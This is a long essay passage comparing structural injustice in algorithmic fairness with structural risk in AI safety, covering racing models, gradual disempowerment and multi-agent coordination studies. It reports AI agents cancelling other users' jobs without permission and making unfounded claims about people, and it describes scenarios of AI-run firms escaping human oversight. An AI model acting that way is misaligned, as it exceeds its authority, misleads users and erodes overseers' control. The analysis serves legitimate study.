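| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| **People labelled high-risk** | 50 | 25 |
| **High-risk people who reoffend** | 30 of 50 (60%) | 15 of 25 (60%) |
| **Low-risk people who reoffend** | 10 of 50 (20%) | 15 of 75 (20%) |
| **Non-reoffenders labelled high-risk** | 20 of 60 (33%) | 10 of 70 (14%) |

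A label means the same thing in both groups, yet a person who does not reoffend is more than twice as likely to be labelled wrongly in the first group as in the second. This happens because 40 people in the first group reoffend and only 30 in the second. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2017 that several common measures of fairness cannot all be satisfied at once when groups reoffend at different rates. Somebody has to choose between these measures, and mathematics alone cannot decide which to use. If the police watch the first group more closely, the difference between 40 and 30 may itself be partly a result of injustice.

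Some philosophers think that choosing the right statistic would still not be enough. Kasirzadeh (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Structural Injustice*, argues that most of these measures concern only a local distribution, such as how one algorithm shares out loans or errors. She describes Mandy, a low-paid single mother much like Sandy. A large technology company arrives in Mandy's city, and its well-paid employees buy property and drive up prices. Her landlord evicts her so that he can renovate and charge more. She can no longer afford to rent, so she applies for a bank loan, which an algorithm now allocates because of the company's involvement.

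Under public pressure, the company makes the algorithm satisfy a measure called equality of opportunity. In lending, this means applicants who would repay a loan have the same chance of getting one, regardless of group. Mandy receives the largest loan available, and the company announces that it has put social justice into practice. But housing costs no less than before, landlords can still evict anyone they like, and the company has as much influence over the city as ever.

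A defender of the measure could answer that nobody expects a lending rule to solve a housing shortage, and that Mandy is better off with a fair chance of a loan than without one. Kasirzadeh does not deny that fair distribution matters. Her argument is strongest against companies that present a fair algorithm as proof of a just outcome, especially when they helped cause the problem, as in Mandy's city.

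Lin and Chen redefine bias. For them, AI bias exists when an AI system interacts with other social conditions to make existing inequalities worse, so that some groups bear undeserved burdens while others gain unearned advantages. A cancer test that was equally accurate for everyone could be biased in this sense if only rich hospitals could buy it. They conclude that developers should aim for a more just society rather than equal statistics, and should sometimes not build a system at all.

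This definition draws attention to harms that checking accuracy would miss. But it could also count almost any useful invention as biased, because rich people usually get inventions first, which can widen a gap for a time. A new cancer drug may widen a gap in this way, but few people would call the drug biased. It would be clearer to say that the test is accurate and that the way hospitals obtain it is unjust.

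Researchers can measure equality so carefully that they forget to ask whether they are measuring something worthwhile. Madaio, Mayfield and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond "Fairness"*, find a long history of this in education. Since the 1960s, test designers have checked whether exam questions are equally hard for Black and white students of the same ability. They have paid less attention to how they define ability, or to whom the tests might harm even when they work as intended. Madaio and colleagues worry that developers of AI for schools assume their products do good, and ask only whether every group gets its share of the benefits.

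Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, defend a more modest role for statistics. Suppose a hospital has decided that the sickest patients should get extra care. Any real system for identifying them will make mistakes, and a statistical test can show whether those mistakes fall more heavily on one group. They call this pattern "structural injustice", but note that they use the term more narrowly than Young, to cover only what researchers can evaluate from a system's data. They agree with Kasirzadeh that passing such a test does not prove that a system is just.

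The hospital study partly supports both sides. The software looked fair when researchers compared patients' costs, but comparing their illnesses exposed the bias. The critics are therefore right that equality in the wrong quantity can hide an injustice, but researchers still needed careful statistical measurement to find it. If the hospital used an algorithm that passed the illness comparison, more Black patients would receive extra care, although many of the obstacles that had kept their spending low would remain.

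### Benchmarks and the people who build AI

Most writing on AI and structural injustice concerns people whom software scores or ranks. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) extends the analysis to the people who build and test the software. Developers compare AI models using benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions with a rule for scoring the answers. High scores bring praise, citations and public trust, so developers work towards whatever the popular benchmarks measure.

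Branford and Kraft rely on a list that Young drew up in 1990 of five "faces of oppression": exploitation, marginalisation, powerlessness, cultural imperialism and violence. Naudts (2024) had already applied Young's work to digital systems in general. Branford and Kraft find the first four faces in benchmarking:

- **Exploitation:** researchers at poorer institutions work to improve scores on public benchmarks, but companies with more money and computing power are better able to profit from the improvements.
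- **Marginalisation:** researchers who cannot afford the computing power, or who work on less widely used languages, get little recognition.
- **Powerlessness:** workers who write and label test questions must follow strict instructions, and the public has to take the resulting scores on trust.
- **Cultural imperialism:** the makers of benchmarks treat what their own culture knows as general knowledge. When Kraft and other colleagues examined 20 sets of test questions, they found that several had too many about men and Western places.

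Branford and Kraft classify the result as "avoidable injustice", McKeown's term, because most people involved mean well but the richest companies could change how the field tests its models.

The charge of cultural imperialism is the most convincing. If the questions in popular benchmarks are mostly about the West and mostly in English, a company gains little by paying for data about other places. Its models then serve people there less well, even if nobody at the company wanted that. The case about data workers is also strong, since many have low and unstable pay and little say over their work, much like the people Young had in mind.

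The account fits AI researchers less well. Young used "powerlessness" to mean the position of people who take orders at work and are not treated with respect. Branford and Kraft admit that skilled researchers should fall outside this definition, but argue that they still have to compete under rules they did not set. That is true of most professions. A scientist who has to work toward a score she thinks is meaningless has a reasonable complaint, but she does not face the threat of domination or deprivation that Young's definition of structural injustice requires.

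Some of their best-known examples are not very structural either. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said that the company's results for its Llama 4 models "were fudged a little bit". OpenAI paid Epoch AI to create FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark, and the two agreed to keep the partnership secret until OpenAI announced its o3 model. In both cases we can name the companies and say what they did, so Browne would probably call this ordinary wrongdoing. The pressure to score well may tempt companies to act this way, but it does not make them blameless.

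Branford and Kraft also claim that many prominent benchmarks do nothing except mislead the public about how human-like AI is becoming and make outsiders feel unable to contribute. They cite a review of 445 language model benchmarks, more than half of which used a disputed definition of what they were measuring or gave none. These flaws are a good reason to distrust a single score. But people can also check the proofs and programs that AI systems produce, so the flaws are not a good reason to treat AI's progress as a myth.

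### Can anyone test a structural explanation?

The structural explanation of the hospital case consists of several claims that researchers can test separately. This helps answer a common complaint about structural explanations, which Himmelreich and Lim acknowledge. The complaint is that an explanation that names no particular people and no mechanism may seem to fit whatever happens, so that "structure" becomes a political label for things nobody has explained.

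Training the algorithm to predict cost kept some Black patients out of the programme. When it was trained to predict illness instead, the share of patients who were Black rose from about 14% to 26.7%.

Another claim is that the health system spends less on Black patients than on other patients who are equally ill. The size of this gap depends on what "equally ill" means. It was $1,801 when the researchers compared patients with the same number of illnesses, and $1,144 when they compared patients with the same particular illnesses. More than a third of the larger gap therefore seems to reflect differences in which illnesses people had.

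The causes of the gap are harder to identify. Himmelreich and Lim divide the likely causes into doctors' behaviour, the distance to hospitals and clinics, and patients' trust in medicine. Researchers tested part of this explanation in Oakland, California, by randomly assigning Black patients to a Black or a white doctor. Patients took up significantly more of the recommended preventive care when the doctor was Black. Because the assignment was random, differences in patients' income or health are unlikely to explain this result. But the experiment did not measure how much of the $1,801 gap this effect accounts for. To test the effect of distance, researchers could check whether spending on Black patients catches up after a clinic opens nearby.

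Researchers also disagree about whether the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades, helps explain Black Americans' distrust of the medical system today. Obermeyer and colleagues cite research that traces this distrust partly to the study's exposure. Himmelreich and Lim cite other research suggesting that too few Black Americans know about Tuskegee for it to be a direct explanation. Evidence can settle this disagreement. Himmelreich and Lim then suggest that the distrust probably comes from widespread stories and stereotypes about the medical system, but they do not say what evidence would count against this, so the complaint about vagueness is fair here.

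Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms*, recommend making such gaps easier to see by drawing a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. For example, arrows could run from ethnicity to access to care, and from access to care to cost. Each arrow is a claim that other people can dispute. Different diagrams can fit the same data equally well, so researchers also need experiments and knowledge from the social sciences to work out which is right.

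Some causes are difficult to measure directly. Kusner and Loftus give the example of a criminal trial in which racism among the jurors may affect the verdict. Researchers who want to know how much a good lawyer helps cannot observe this racism, but they can calculate how much their estimate would change if it were mild or severe. The larger the change, the more their conclusion depends on finding out how severe the racism was. Experiments may also understate discrimination. Researchers can send doctors two patient profiles that differ only in the name, but a name is only a small part of what race means in someone's life.

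The broadest structural claims are the hardest to test. Himmelreich and Lim argue that many small disadvantages, such as a low score from hospital software, add up over a lifetime and help to explain why Black Americans are in worse health on average. To check this, researchers would have to follow the same people for decades through their schools, jobs, homes and hospitals. Obermeyer and colleagues had three years of records from one hospital, which are enough to show how the software went wrong but not how much it affected anyone's life.

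## How can AI be dangerous when it works as intended and nobody misuses it?

The hospital software predicted costs accurately, as its makers intended, and nobody used it to hurt anyone. AI safety researchers also worry about harm of this kind, though most of what they fear has not happened yet. In 2019, analysts usually sorted the dangers of AI into accidents and misuse. In an accident, a system does something its makers did not intend, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. In misuse, somebody uses a system to do wrong, for example by turning a drone into a flying bomb. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that year that this division misses a great deal, because a technology can also do harm by changing which choices make sense for people.

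### Railway timetables and hidden submarines

Their historical example is the First World War. European armies depended on railways to move their soldiers, and the trains ran on interlocking schedules, so a government had to decide quickly whether to mobilise and could hardly mobilise only part of its army. If it waited, its enemy's troops might already be in place. Even a government that wanted only to defend itself therefore had reason to mobilise early, which its neighbours could easily mistake for preparation to attack. The trains worked as designed and nobody misused them, but they may have helped turn a crisis into a world war. Historians still disagree about how much the railways mattered.

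Anyone who looks only for accidents and misuse will concentrate on the last step before the harm, such as an engineer's mistake or a criminal's plan. The obvious remedies are then better engineering, ethical guidelines and punishment, none of which would have helped much in 1914. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test is to imagine that one person had behaved differently. By that test, a single railway planner made little difference, since another officer would have drawn up much the same timetable. But the Russian tsar or the German emperor could perhaps have limited the war by refusing to mobilise, whereas no skier in an avalanche has that much influence over the mountain. A risk can therefore be structural from the point of view of most people involved, but not from that of the most powerful.

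AI could change nuclear deterrence much as railways changed mobilisation. Deterrence depends on a country being able to retaliate after an enemy has attacked it, which is called a "second strike", so countries hide some of their missiles in submarines. If AI became good enough at analysing sensor data for one country to find its rival's submarines, the rival might fear losing its missiles in a crisis and feel pressure to launch them first, even if it never wanted a war. This could happen without any AI system malfunctioning or firing a weapon. Zwetsloot and Dafoe offered the case as an illustration and said that its plausibility remained to be seen.

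They expected similar effects elsewhere. If AI helps hackers more than it helps defenders, governments will be tempted to break into each other's networks before a crisis begins. AI might also favour very large companies, make it cheaper to replace workers, or make personal data more profitable to collect.

Existing structures also influence how people build and use AI. Bob Work, a former American deputy defence secretary, knew that autonomous weapons could cause accidents, and thought the United States would adopt them only if its adversaries did so first and gained an advantage from the weapons' speed. But if every defence ministry thinks as he does, the suspicion that one has started may be enough to make the others follow. Commercial competition can have the same effect. At Uber, engineers worried about looking worse than their rivals had switched off a self-driving car's emergency brake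 before a fatal crash in 2018.

### A kind of risk or a way of looking at it?

The Uber crash was an accident, but it also had a structural cause, so "structural" cannot simply be a third category alongside "accident" and "misuse". Clarke and Whittlestone (2022), in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, recommend treating it as a perspective we can take on any risk. Taking this perspective means asking which incentives make harmful actions more likely, even among competent and well-meaning people. For example, a scientist may publish a language model to build her reputation, and a propagandist may then use it to spread lies. The propagandist misuses the model, but the scientist's incentives helped make that possible.

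If Clarke and Whittlestone are right, it makes no sense to ask what proportion of the danger from AI is structural. We can still ask how much a particular danger depends on people's incentives, and how far changing them would help. They also find it useful to pick out some groups of cases, such as risks that do not look like AI risks. One example would be a nuclear war that began because AI had exposed a country's submarines. In a later comment, Clarke went further and said that the category mostly adds confusion. Things go wrong because of bad intentions, incompetence or incentives, and often because of all three.

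Other safety researchers still use a separate category. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter, lists "systemic risks" alongside misuse and misalignment, its term for AI systems that pursue the wrong goals. The systemic risks include mass unemployment and the concentration of power. The chapter classifies races between developers as an "amplifier" that makes every kind of risk worse, so a count of its systemic risks would leave out the best-known structural danger in AI safety.

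The choice also affects how safety researchers see the problems that ethicists study. Zwetsloot and Dafoe mentioned accidental algorithmic bias as a risk that individual companies can appropriately handle. By their test, the bias in the hospital software was barely structural, since its maker could remove most of it from the scores by predicting something other than cost. But someone following Clarke and Whittlestone's advice would also ask why cost had been the standard target across the industry and why hospitals spent less on Black patients, which changing one company's software would not have explained.

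### Two labs and one prize

Safety researchers have studied racing more closely than any other structural cause of risk. Suppose two AI labs compete for a prize worth 10, and a disaster would leave both with nothing. If both are careful, there is no disaster and each has an even chance of winning, so each can expect 5. If only one goes fast, there is a 20% chance of disaster, and otherwise the fast lab wins nine times out of ten. It can expect 0.8 × 0.9 × 10 = 7.2, while its careful rival can expect 0.8 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.8. If both go fast, the chance of disaster is 40%, and each can expect 0.6 × 0.5 × 10 = 3.

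| | Chance of disaster | What each lab can expect |
|---|---|---|
| **Both careful** | 0% | 5 each |
| **One fast, one careful** | 20% | 7.2 for the fast lab, 0.8 for the careful one |
| **Both fast** | 40% | 3 each |

This is a collective-action problem. Each lab has a higher expected payoff if it goes fast, whether its rival goes slow (7.2 rather than 5) or fast (3 rather than 0.8). Both therefore go fast and can expect 3 each, when they could have had 5 each if both had gone slow. The disaster itself might well be an accident, but the labs' incentives explain why both accepted a 40% chance of it.

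The table covers only the two labs. A disaster could also kill or impoverish people who had no share in the prize, and the labs have no reason to count those losses unless they care about them or the law makes them pay. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the pressure to race into three parts: neglect of this harm to others, the wish to beat a rival, and impatience for results. A lab with no rival could still go too fast because of the first and third.

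The example also assumes that losing the race is as bad for a lab as a disaster, since the lab gets nothing either way. Suppose instead that each lab would value its rival's safe success at 6, perhaps because everyone would benefit from the new medicines. If both are careful, each can expect 8, and a lab that switched to going fast would get only about 7.7. If the rival is fast, a careful lab can expect about 5.1, and a fast one 4.8. Being careful is now the best choice whatever the other lab does, even though the technology and the chances of disaster are the same as before. With these odds, the labs stop racing once they value a rival's success at more than about 5.2, or a little over half the prize.

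### When racing stops being the best choice

How bad it is to lose matters just as much in the best-known model of an AI race, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In this model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety builds the AI first. The winner's safety level is also its chance of avoiding disaster, so a team that chooses 0.7 and wins has a 30% chance of causing one.

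Armstrong and colleagues call the teams' dislike of each other's success "enmity". At an enmity of 1, a team thinks a rival's safe success is as bad as a disaster, and at 0 it does not mind who wins. If no team knows any team's skill, including its own, each chooses a safety level equal to the maximum skill divided by the product of the enmity and the number of teams, capped at 1, which is full safety. With a maximum skill of 1 and an enmity of 1, two teams each choose a safety level of one half, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. If the two teams' enmity falls to one half, both choose full safety and the chance of disaster falls to zero.

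The most surprising result concerns information. The table gives the chance of disaster that the formulas imply for two teams with an enmity of 1.

| What the teams know | Maximum skill of 1 | Maximum skill of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Nobody's skill** | 50% | 0% |
| **Only their own skill** | 67% | 33% |
| **Everyone's skill** | 67% | 42% |

A higher maximum skill level makes every version of the race safer, because skill then matters more relative to cutting corners. Knowledge makes the race more dangerous, because a team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has more reason to cut corners.

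This result does not hold in every race. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that adjust their speed over time. A disaster can happen whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of what people know about safety, and it would end both firms' profits for good. According to the summary in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, hidden capabilities make restraint harder to maintain in this model. Information has a different use here because the firms can respond to each other, whereas the teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose a level of safety once. A firm can hardly reward a rival for slowing down if it cannot see how fast the rival is going.

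Making the technology safer may not end a race either. Fudenberg and Koh find that two firms can go on racing forever even when safety research advances almost as fast as the firms can. They keep racing because the risk of disaster is low, and a high risk would rule this out. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) describes a similar effect between countries. If countries have been avoiding the most dangerous version of a technology, making that version safer can tempt them to use it, which cancels some or all of the safety gain.

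Stafford and colleagues also studied races in which one country is behind. If the two countries are bitter enemies and the one behind is fairly capable, it may risk using an unsafe version of the technology to get ahead, so the danger to both falls if it catches up by other means. If they are only moderately hostile, or the country behind is hopelessly far back, it will wait, and the race becomes more dangerous if the gap closes. Preserving one country's lead could therefore make a disaster more or less likely, depending on how hostile the countries are to each other.

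In the example of the two labs, a bad enough disaster would stop the race. If each lab lost 12 in a disaster instead of ending up with nothing, both would do better to be careful whatever the other did. But *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model in which the players race however large the catastrophe is. One way to get this result is to assume that a player's own restraint would not make a disaster less likely, because a rival would cause it anyway. The player then loses the same amount in a disaster whether it races or not, so it might as well try to win. Lab leaders who say "if we don't build it, somebody else will" are relying on this assumption, so it matters a great deal whether it is true of their lab.

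*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) offers a more hopeful model, in which two countries choose between racing and a moratorium. If there is no catastrophe, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 minus the winner's advantage. A country that races and wins has an 85% chance of avoiding catastrophe, so even if racing guaranteed victory, its expected payoff would be only 0.85. If the winner's advantage is 0.2, an equally matched country can expect 0.9 from a moratorium that both observe, so it has no selfish reason to break it. If the advantage is close to 1, it may prefer to race.

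The models have more in common than their conclusions suggest. In them, competitors race when they think losing would be almost as bad as a catastrophe, and when cutting corners gives them a large advantage. They are more likely to hold back when they could live with a rival's success and believe that their own caution makes a difference. But we can't learn from any model how much an actual lab or government would mind losing. Real companies also have options that simple models leave out, such as a temporary delay like the one Anthropic announced in November 2026. People also don't always play such games alike. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a race game in which unsafe development earns more in every round but can make the winner lose the prize at the end. Language models playing it tended towards extreme strategies, while human players varied more.

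### Losing influence little by little

A race may end in a disaster that everyone notices, but Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control over their future without one, even if no AI system ever rebelled or suddenly became much more capable. Gradual disempowerment is the slow loss of human influence as institutions come to depend on AI instead of people.

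Kulveit and colleagues begin by asking why economies and governments serve people even as well as they do. They think this is partly because people steer these institutions on purpose, by voting, striking or boycotting companies, but more because the institutions cannot run without people. In the United States, about 60% of national income pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of the economy. Companies produce what people want largely because people have money, and most people have money because companies need their work. Kulveit and colleagues think we tend to overlook this dependence because we have never seen an economy without it.

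Governments also need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and even a dictator needs police officers who will obey. Governments that live mainly on oil revenue, which political scientists call "rentier states", need their citizens' taxes less and can more easily ignore what those citizens want. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies would be in a similar position, and automated police would not refuse an order to break up a protest.

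Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument to culture. Ideas have always spread through people, so a belief that ruined its believers tended to disappear with them. If AI systems can write, recommend and repeat ideas to one another, a harmful belief could keep spreading without human help.

People can lose influence without anyone wanting them to. A company that insists on human approval for every decision will be slower than one that lets AI decide, and may lose its customers. Governments that compete for military or economic power are under similar pressure. The early effects may also be pleasant. Kulveit and colleagues include a simple projection in which wages rise while some tasks still need people, then collapse shortly before AI can do everything. Workers who judged by their pay would see no reason to object until late in the process.

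Kulveit and colleagues argue that having institutions restrain each other can shift the problem from one institution to another. If governments tax AI companies and share out the money, for instance, people who live on the payments depend on the state more than they did as workers, while the state depends on them less. Companies that profit from AI can also use their money to influence elections and public opinion.

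In the milder outcome, people stay rich but have little say in what happens. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy until many cannot afford what they need to live. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in human extinction, and that nobody has a plausible plan to prevent it. They think it could happen even if every AI system did what its owner asked. They argue only that institutions now give people roughly what they want and might stop doing so, not that today's institutions are just.

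People may lose influence well before AI can replace them entirely. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, predicts that workers will first compete with teams of people and AI. If a manager on such a team lets an AI assistant make most of her choices, her work may reflect her values less. If these teams are still faster or cheaper than people working alone, they will do more of the important work over time.

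### Processes that do not depend on who takes part

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, had told a similar story four years earlier. His post *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) is about processes that tend to continue no matter who carries out each step. He compares them to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one of them stops to look in a shop window, the rest keep going and she soon catches up. Different people lead at different times, but the group still arrives. It may even be easier to persuade the whole group to eat somewhere else than one person to leave the group.

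Critch's main example is an imagined economy he calls the "production web". Companies sell software that can do a manager's job, and businesses that do not use it fall behind. The most automated businesses begin to trade mainly with each other. They make cheap goods for everyone, so it is hard to prove in court that they are doing any harm. Regulators cannot keep up. By the time people realise that these businesses are not serving them, they are too dependent on the businesses to shut them down. The businesses then use up farmland, water and even oxygen, and humanity dies out.

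Critch then changes the details. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, the banks automate themselves instead of falling behind, and countries with strict rules relax them after seeing their neighbours get rich. The ending is the same each time because competition rewards whoever produces more and faster. Critch compares this pressure to a control loop, like a thermostat that brings a room back to the same temperature no matter who opens the window.

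Clarke and Whittlestone consider this essentially the same idea as Zwetsloot and Dafoe's avalanche. Critch thinks Zwetsloot and Dafoe paid too little attention to what keeps a harmful process going, and his idea adds something here. A steep slope explains why an avalanche is likely, but not why the snow would pile up again after somebody cleared it. A thermostat-like process would undo a partial remedy. For example, if one country made its companies keep human managers, their business might move to companies abroad. Critch does not think all such processes are bad. Competition between firms to find better ways of regulating AI could protect people in the same self-sustaining way.

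The stories explain the idea better than they support it. All the versions end the same way because Critch wrote them that way, and he could have written one in which the banks' new reporting rules worked. To show that a real process is robust in his sense, researchers would have to find cases in which people removed or reformed some of the participants and the outcome stayed the same.

### Objections to the gradual story

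Some safety researchers have objected that the production web depends on ordinary misaligned AI. If a company's AI served its shareholders, it would warn them as things got worse and put some of its resources into keeping them alive. Critch replied that the trouble could start with the shareholders' own representatives. A board of directors might find that regular meetings with its automated chief executive were slowing the company down, and tell the executive to stop asking for approval. Every board that did this would regret losing control, but none could risk having the only slow company. This explains how a board could lose control of its company. It less clearly explains why the company would let its owners starve, since feeding them would cost a rich company very little.

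*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) raises a different problem for Kulveit and colleagues and for the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who has described a catastrophe that builds up from many smaller harms. Both accounts need to justify their assumption that AI will keep improving without interruption while people lose influence, because chip factories, power stations and research labs depend on stable governments and supply chains. A society in which voters, workers and officials were losing influence might not keep these running, and progress could stall before people had lost much. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that AI would be running the factories by then, but they would have to explain how AI came to run them before the disruption began.

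The comparison with oil states is suggestive but not conclusive. Norway earns a lot from oil and is still a democracy, probably because it had strong democratic institutions before it found any. This gives some hope that today's democracies could stay democratic after their governments stopped needing income tax. But Norway's government still needs Norwegians to staff its offices and its army, so it has not faced the full situation that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

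People might also keep their influence by owning shares in AI companies, even if nobody needs their work. Kulveit and colleagues accept that ownership or government payments could keep people well off for a time, but they doubt that owners would stay in control once decisions became too fast and complicated for them to follow. How quickly that would happen is an empirical question. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking it by measuring, for example, the share of major company decisions that AI makes and how much money it spends without supervision.

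### What happens when every user has an AI agent

Researchers can already test a small part of the structural argument, because many people now give tasks to AI agents that must share resources with other people's agents. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) compared giving each user a separate agent with having a single agent, the "coordinator", serve everyone. They tested up to five models in 77 scenarios, usually running each scenario 20 times per arrangement. The tasks were well within the models' abilities, so that any difference would come from how the agents worked together.

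In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers shared an overnight computing allowance that was too small for all their jobs. In another, four programmers each wanted to add a correction to shared software before a deadline. In a third, urgent patients needed appointments at a fully booked clinic, so an agent had to move another patient's appointment. The table shows the results for two of Anthropic's models when the separate agents could send each other messages. The clinic figures are the share of urgent patients who got an appointment in time without another patient losing theirs for good. The other figures are percentages of the best possible result.

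| | Opus 5, one coordinator | Opus 5, separate agents | Sonnet 5, one coordinator | Sonnet 5, separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Shared computing allowance** | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| **Shared software deadline** | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| **Urgent clinic appointments** | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In the last setting, personal assistants placed a group order or booking, and one user had a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the separate agents. When agents could not send messages, they rarely honoured it. With the shared computing allowance, agents that could not send messages achieved 7% (Opus 5) and 2% (Sonnet 5) of the best result.

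Larger groups did worse partly because many agents did nothing. As the number of researchers rose from 4 to 16, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. Paliskara and colleagues think no agent took responsibility for deciding which jobs mattered most. When they added a lead agent that had no jobs of its own and told it to rank everyone's jobs by value, groups of 4 and 8 did better than the coordinator.

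Some of this happened while the agents were not working as intended. Agents based on OpenAI's and Alibaba's models cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without permission about 4 to 7 times per run, although runs with such interference usually scored higher. In the group orders, agents based on Anthropic's models made an unfounded claim about somebody in more than half of their runs, according to another AI model that judged the transcripts. Paliskara and colleagues did not check that model's judgments against people's.

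The coordinator also saw every request, an advantage unrelated to conflicting interests. In the group orders, somebody had almost always sent the special request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had it in view only about half to two-thirds of the time. Paliskara and colleagues reran the failed orders with a software rule that blocked payment until the agent had read its messages. With Opus 5, 73% of the reruns succeeded under this rule, compared with 46% when nothing changed and 47% when only one lead agent could pay.

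At the clinic, the agents' own behavior was a large part of the problem. Many Opus 5 agents booked urgent patients for a later day because they tended not to move routine appointments. When the separate agents were instructed to book urgent patients the same day and to act on what they heard from other callers, they succeeded in 95% of cases, compared with the coordinator's original 84%. This can still count as structural under Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test, since changing one agent out of several dozen would have helped few patients. But the improvement did not require changing the patients' competing interests or the number of appointments.

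*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes a related experiment that almost entirely removed the conflict of interest. Agents with jobs to finish had been avoiding a service that a report described as out of action. The researchers sent one agent there and it succeeded, which left nine agents with jobs to do. They could finish eight of those jobs if they split up well between that service and the one they had been using, but they had identical instructions and could not see each other's choices. In some runs, all nine learned of the success, drew the same reasonable conclusion and crowded into the reopened service, leaving the other unused. If they had known what each service could handle and each had picked the reopened one with 81% probability, they would have finished about 7.3 jobs on average, more than they did by all making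 the same choice.

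## Do the two ideas describe the same mechanism?

When nine AI agents crowd into one service, a city runs short of cheap flats, or two labs race towards a disaster, everyone involved acts sensibly, but together they produce a result that none of them wanted. Both groups of researchers see this pattern well outside their own subject. Zwetsloot and Dafoe want AI policy analysts to learn from historians and social scientists, who already study how segregation, war and climate change can come about without anyone intending them. In her lecture, Young counts global warming and volatile financial systems among the world's structural problems, alongside unemployment.

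In both accounts, other people could usually take the participants' places without changing much. If one young professional had not bought a renovated flat in Sandy's building, another probably would have. But the two accounts make slightly different claims. Young says that nobody can trace a particular part of the harm to a particular person, while Zwetsloot and Dafoe say that the danger would remain if one person behaved differently. Either claim can be true without the other. We may know which officer drew up a railway timetable in 1914 and still think that any other officer would have drawn up the same one. If a measure passes by one vote in a secret ballot, nobody can tell who voted for it, yet each person who did could have changed the result.

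Both accounts also include feedback. Young says people strengthen rules and resources by acting on them, and Critch describes processes that work like thermostats. In her chapter of Browne and McKeown's collection, the philosopher Sally Haslanger gives three reasons why people keep unjust structures going: other people understand behaviour that follows custom, existing practices give some people the power to maintain them, and physical conditions are difficult to change. Models of AI races usually leave out custom and rely on the fear of losing.

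Widely used software can produce both kinds of harm. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) points out that if many institutions depend on one biased language model, its errors will appear in hiring, lending and content moderation at once. Similarly, financial firms whose models were trained on similar data may all react to a crisis in the same way and make it worse. In both examples, institutions that seem independent make the same mistake at the same time, which leads to discrimination in the first case and market turmoil in the second.

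### Schelling's chessboard

The economist Thomas Schelling devised a model of segregation that both AI ethics and AI safety researchers could use as an example. In the version in his book *Micromotives and Macrobehavior* (1978), two kinds of coin on a chessboard stand for two groups of people. Each person wants more than a third of their neighbours to belong to their own group, and if too few do, moves to an empty square where enough do. Schelling started with a pattern in which the two groups alternated and everyone was content. He then removed some coins at random and added a few. Some people now had too few neighbours from their own group, so they moved, which left others with too few. The board ended up divided into large blocks, although everyone would have been happy to live in a mixed area, even as a minority.

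Schelling also studied "tipping", in which a whole neighbourhood changes once a few people leave. Suppose ten white households live in a building. One leaves for a new job and a Black household moves in. Of the nine white households that remain, the least tolerant wants the building to be at least 95% white, the next at least 85%, and so on down to 15%. The building is now 90% white, so the least tolerant household leaves and another Black household replaces it. The white share falls to 80%, so the next household leaves too. This continues until no white households remain, although four of the nine would have been content to live in a building where most households were Black.

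One household can change the outcome here. If the household that wanted 85% had been satisfied with 75%, the process would have stopped with eight white households still in the building. In a district of thousands, another household would usually have nearly the same threshold, so replacing one would matter much less. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test therefore works better for large groups than for small ones, such as two or three AI labs in a race.

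Schelling was also a leading theorist of nuclear deterrence. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he described how two countries might each be tempted to attack for fear that the other was about to. This is close to Zwetsloot and Dafoe's example of the submarines that AI might find. Schelling had therefore used similar tools on both kinds of problem long before anyone applied the word "structural" to AI.

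The main objection to using the chessboard to explain real segregation is that much of the segregation in American cities was deliberate. From 1934, the Federal Housing Administration insured mortgages but largely refused to do so in Black districts. Many deeds barred owners from selling to Black buyers, and courts enforced these clauses until the Supreme Court ended the practice in 1948. Richard Rothstein argues in *The Color of Law* (2017) that government policy did more than private choice to divide the cities. Schelling said he was setting aside organised discrimination and income differences, not denying that they mattered.

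His model may still help explain why segregation outlasted the policies that officials deliberately used to create it. People's choices can sustain segregation even if they don't intend to. Once the building in the example has tipped, no white household will move back alone, because even the most tolerant wants a white share of 15% and would find only 10%. The same would be true after the repeal of a law that had forced the white households out.

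Schelling's model also leaves out what makes segregation unjust. It doesn't include money, schools or jobs, and neither group gains power over the other. The model shows how people can end up living apart, but we need something like Young's account of families leaving for the suburbs to explain why one group is worse off.

### Harms that the powerful share

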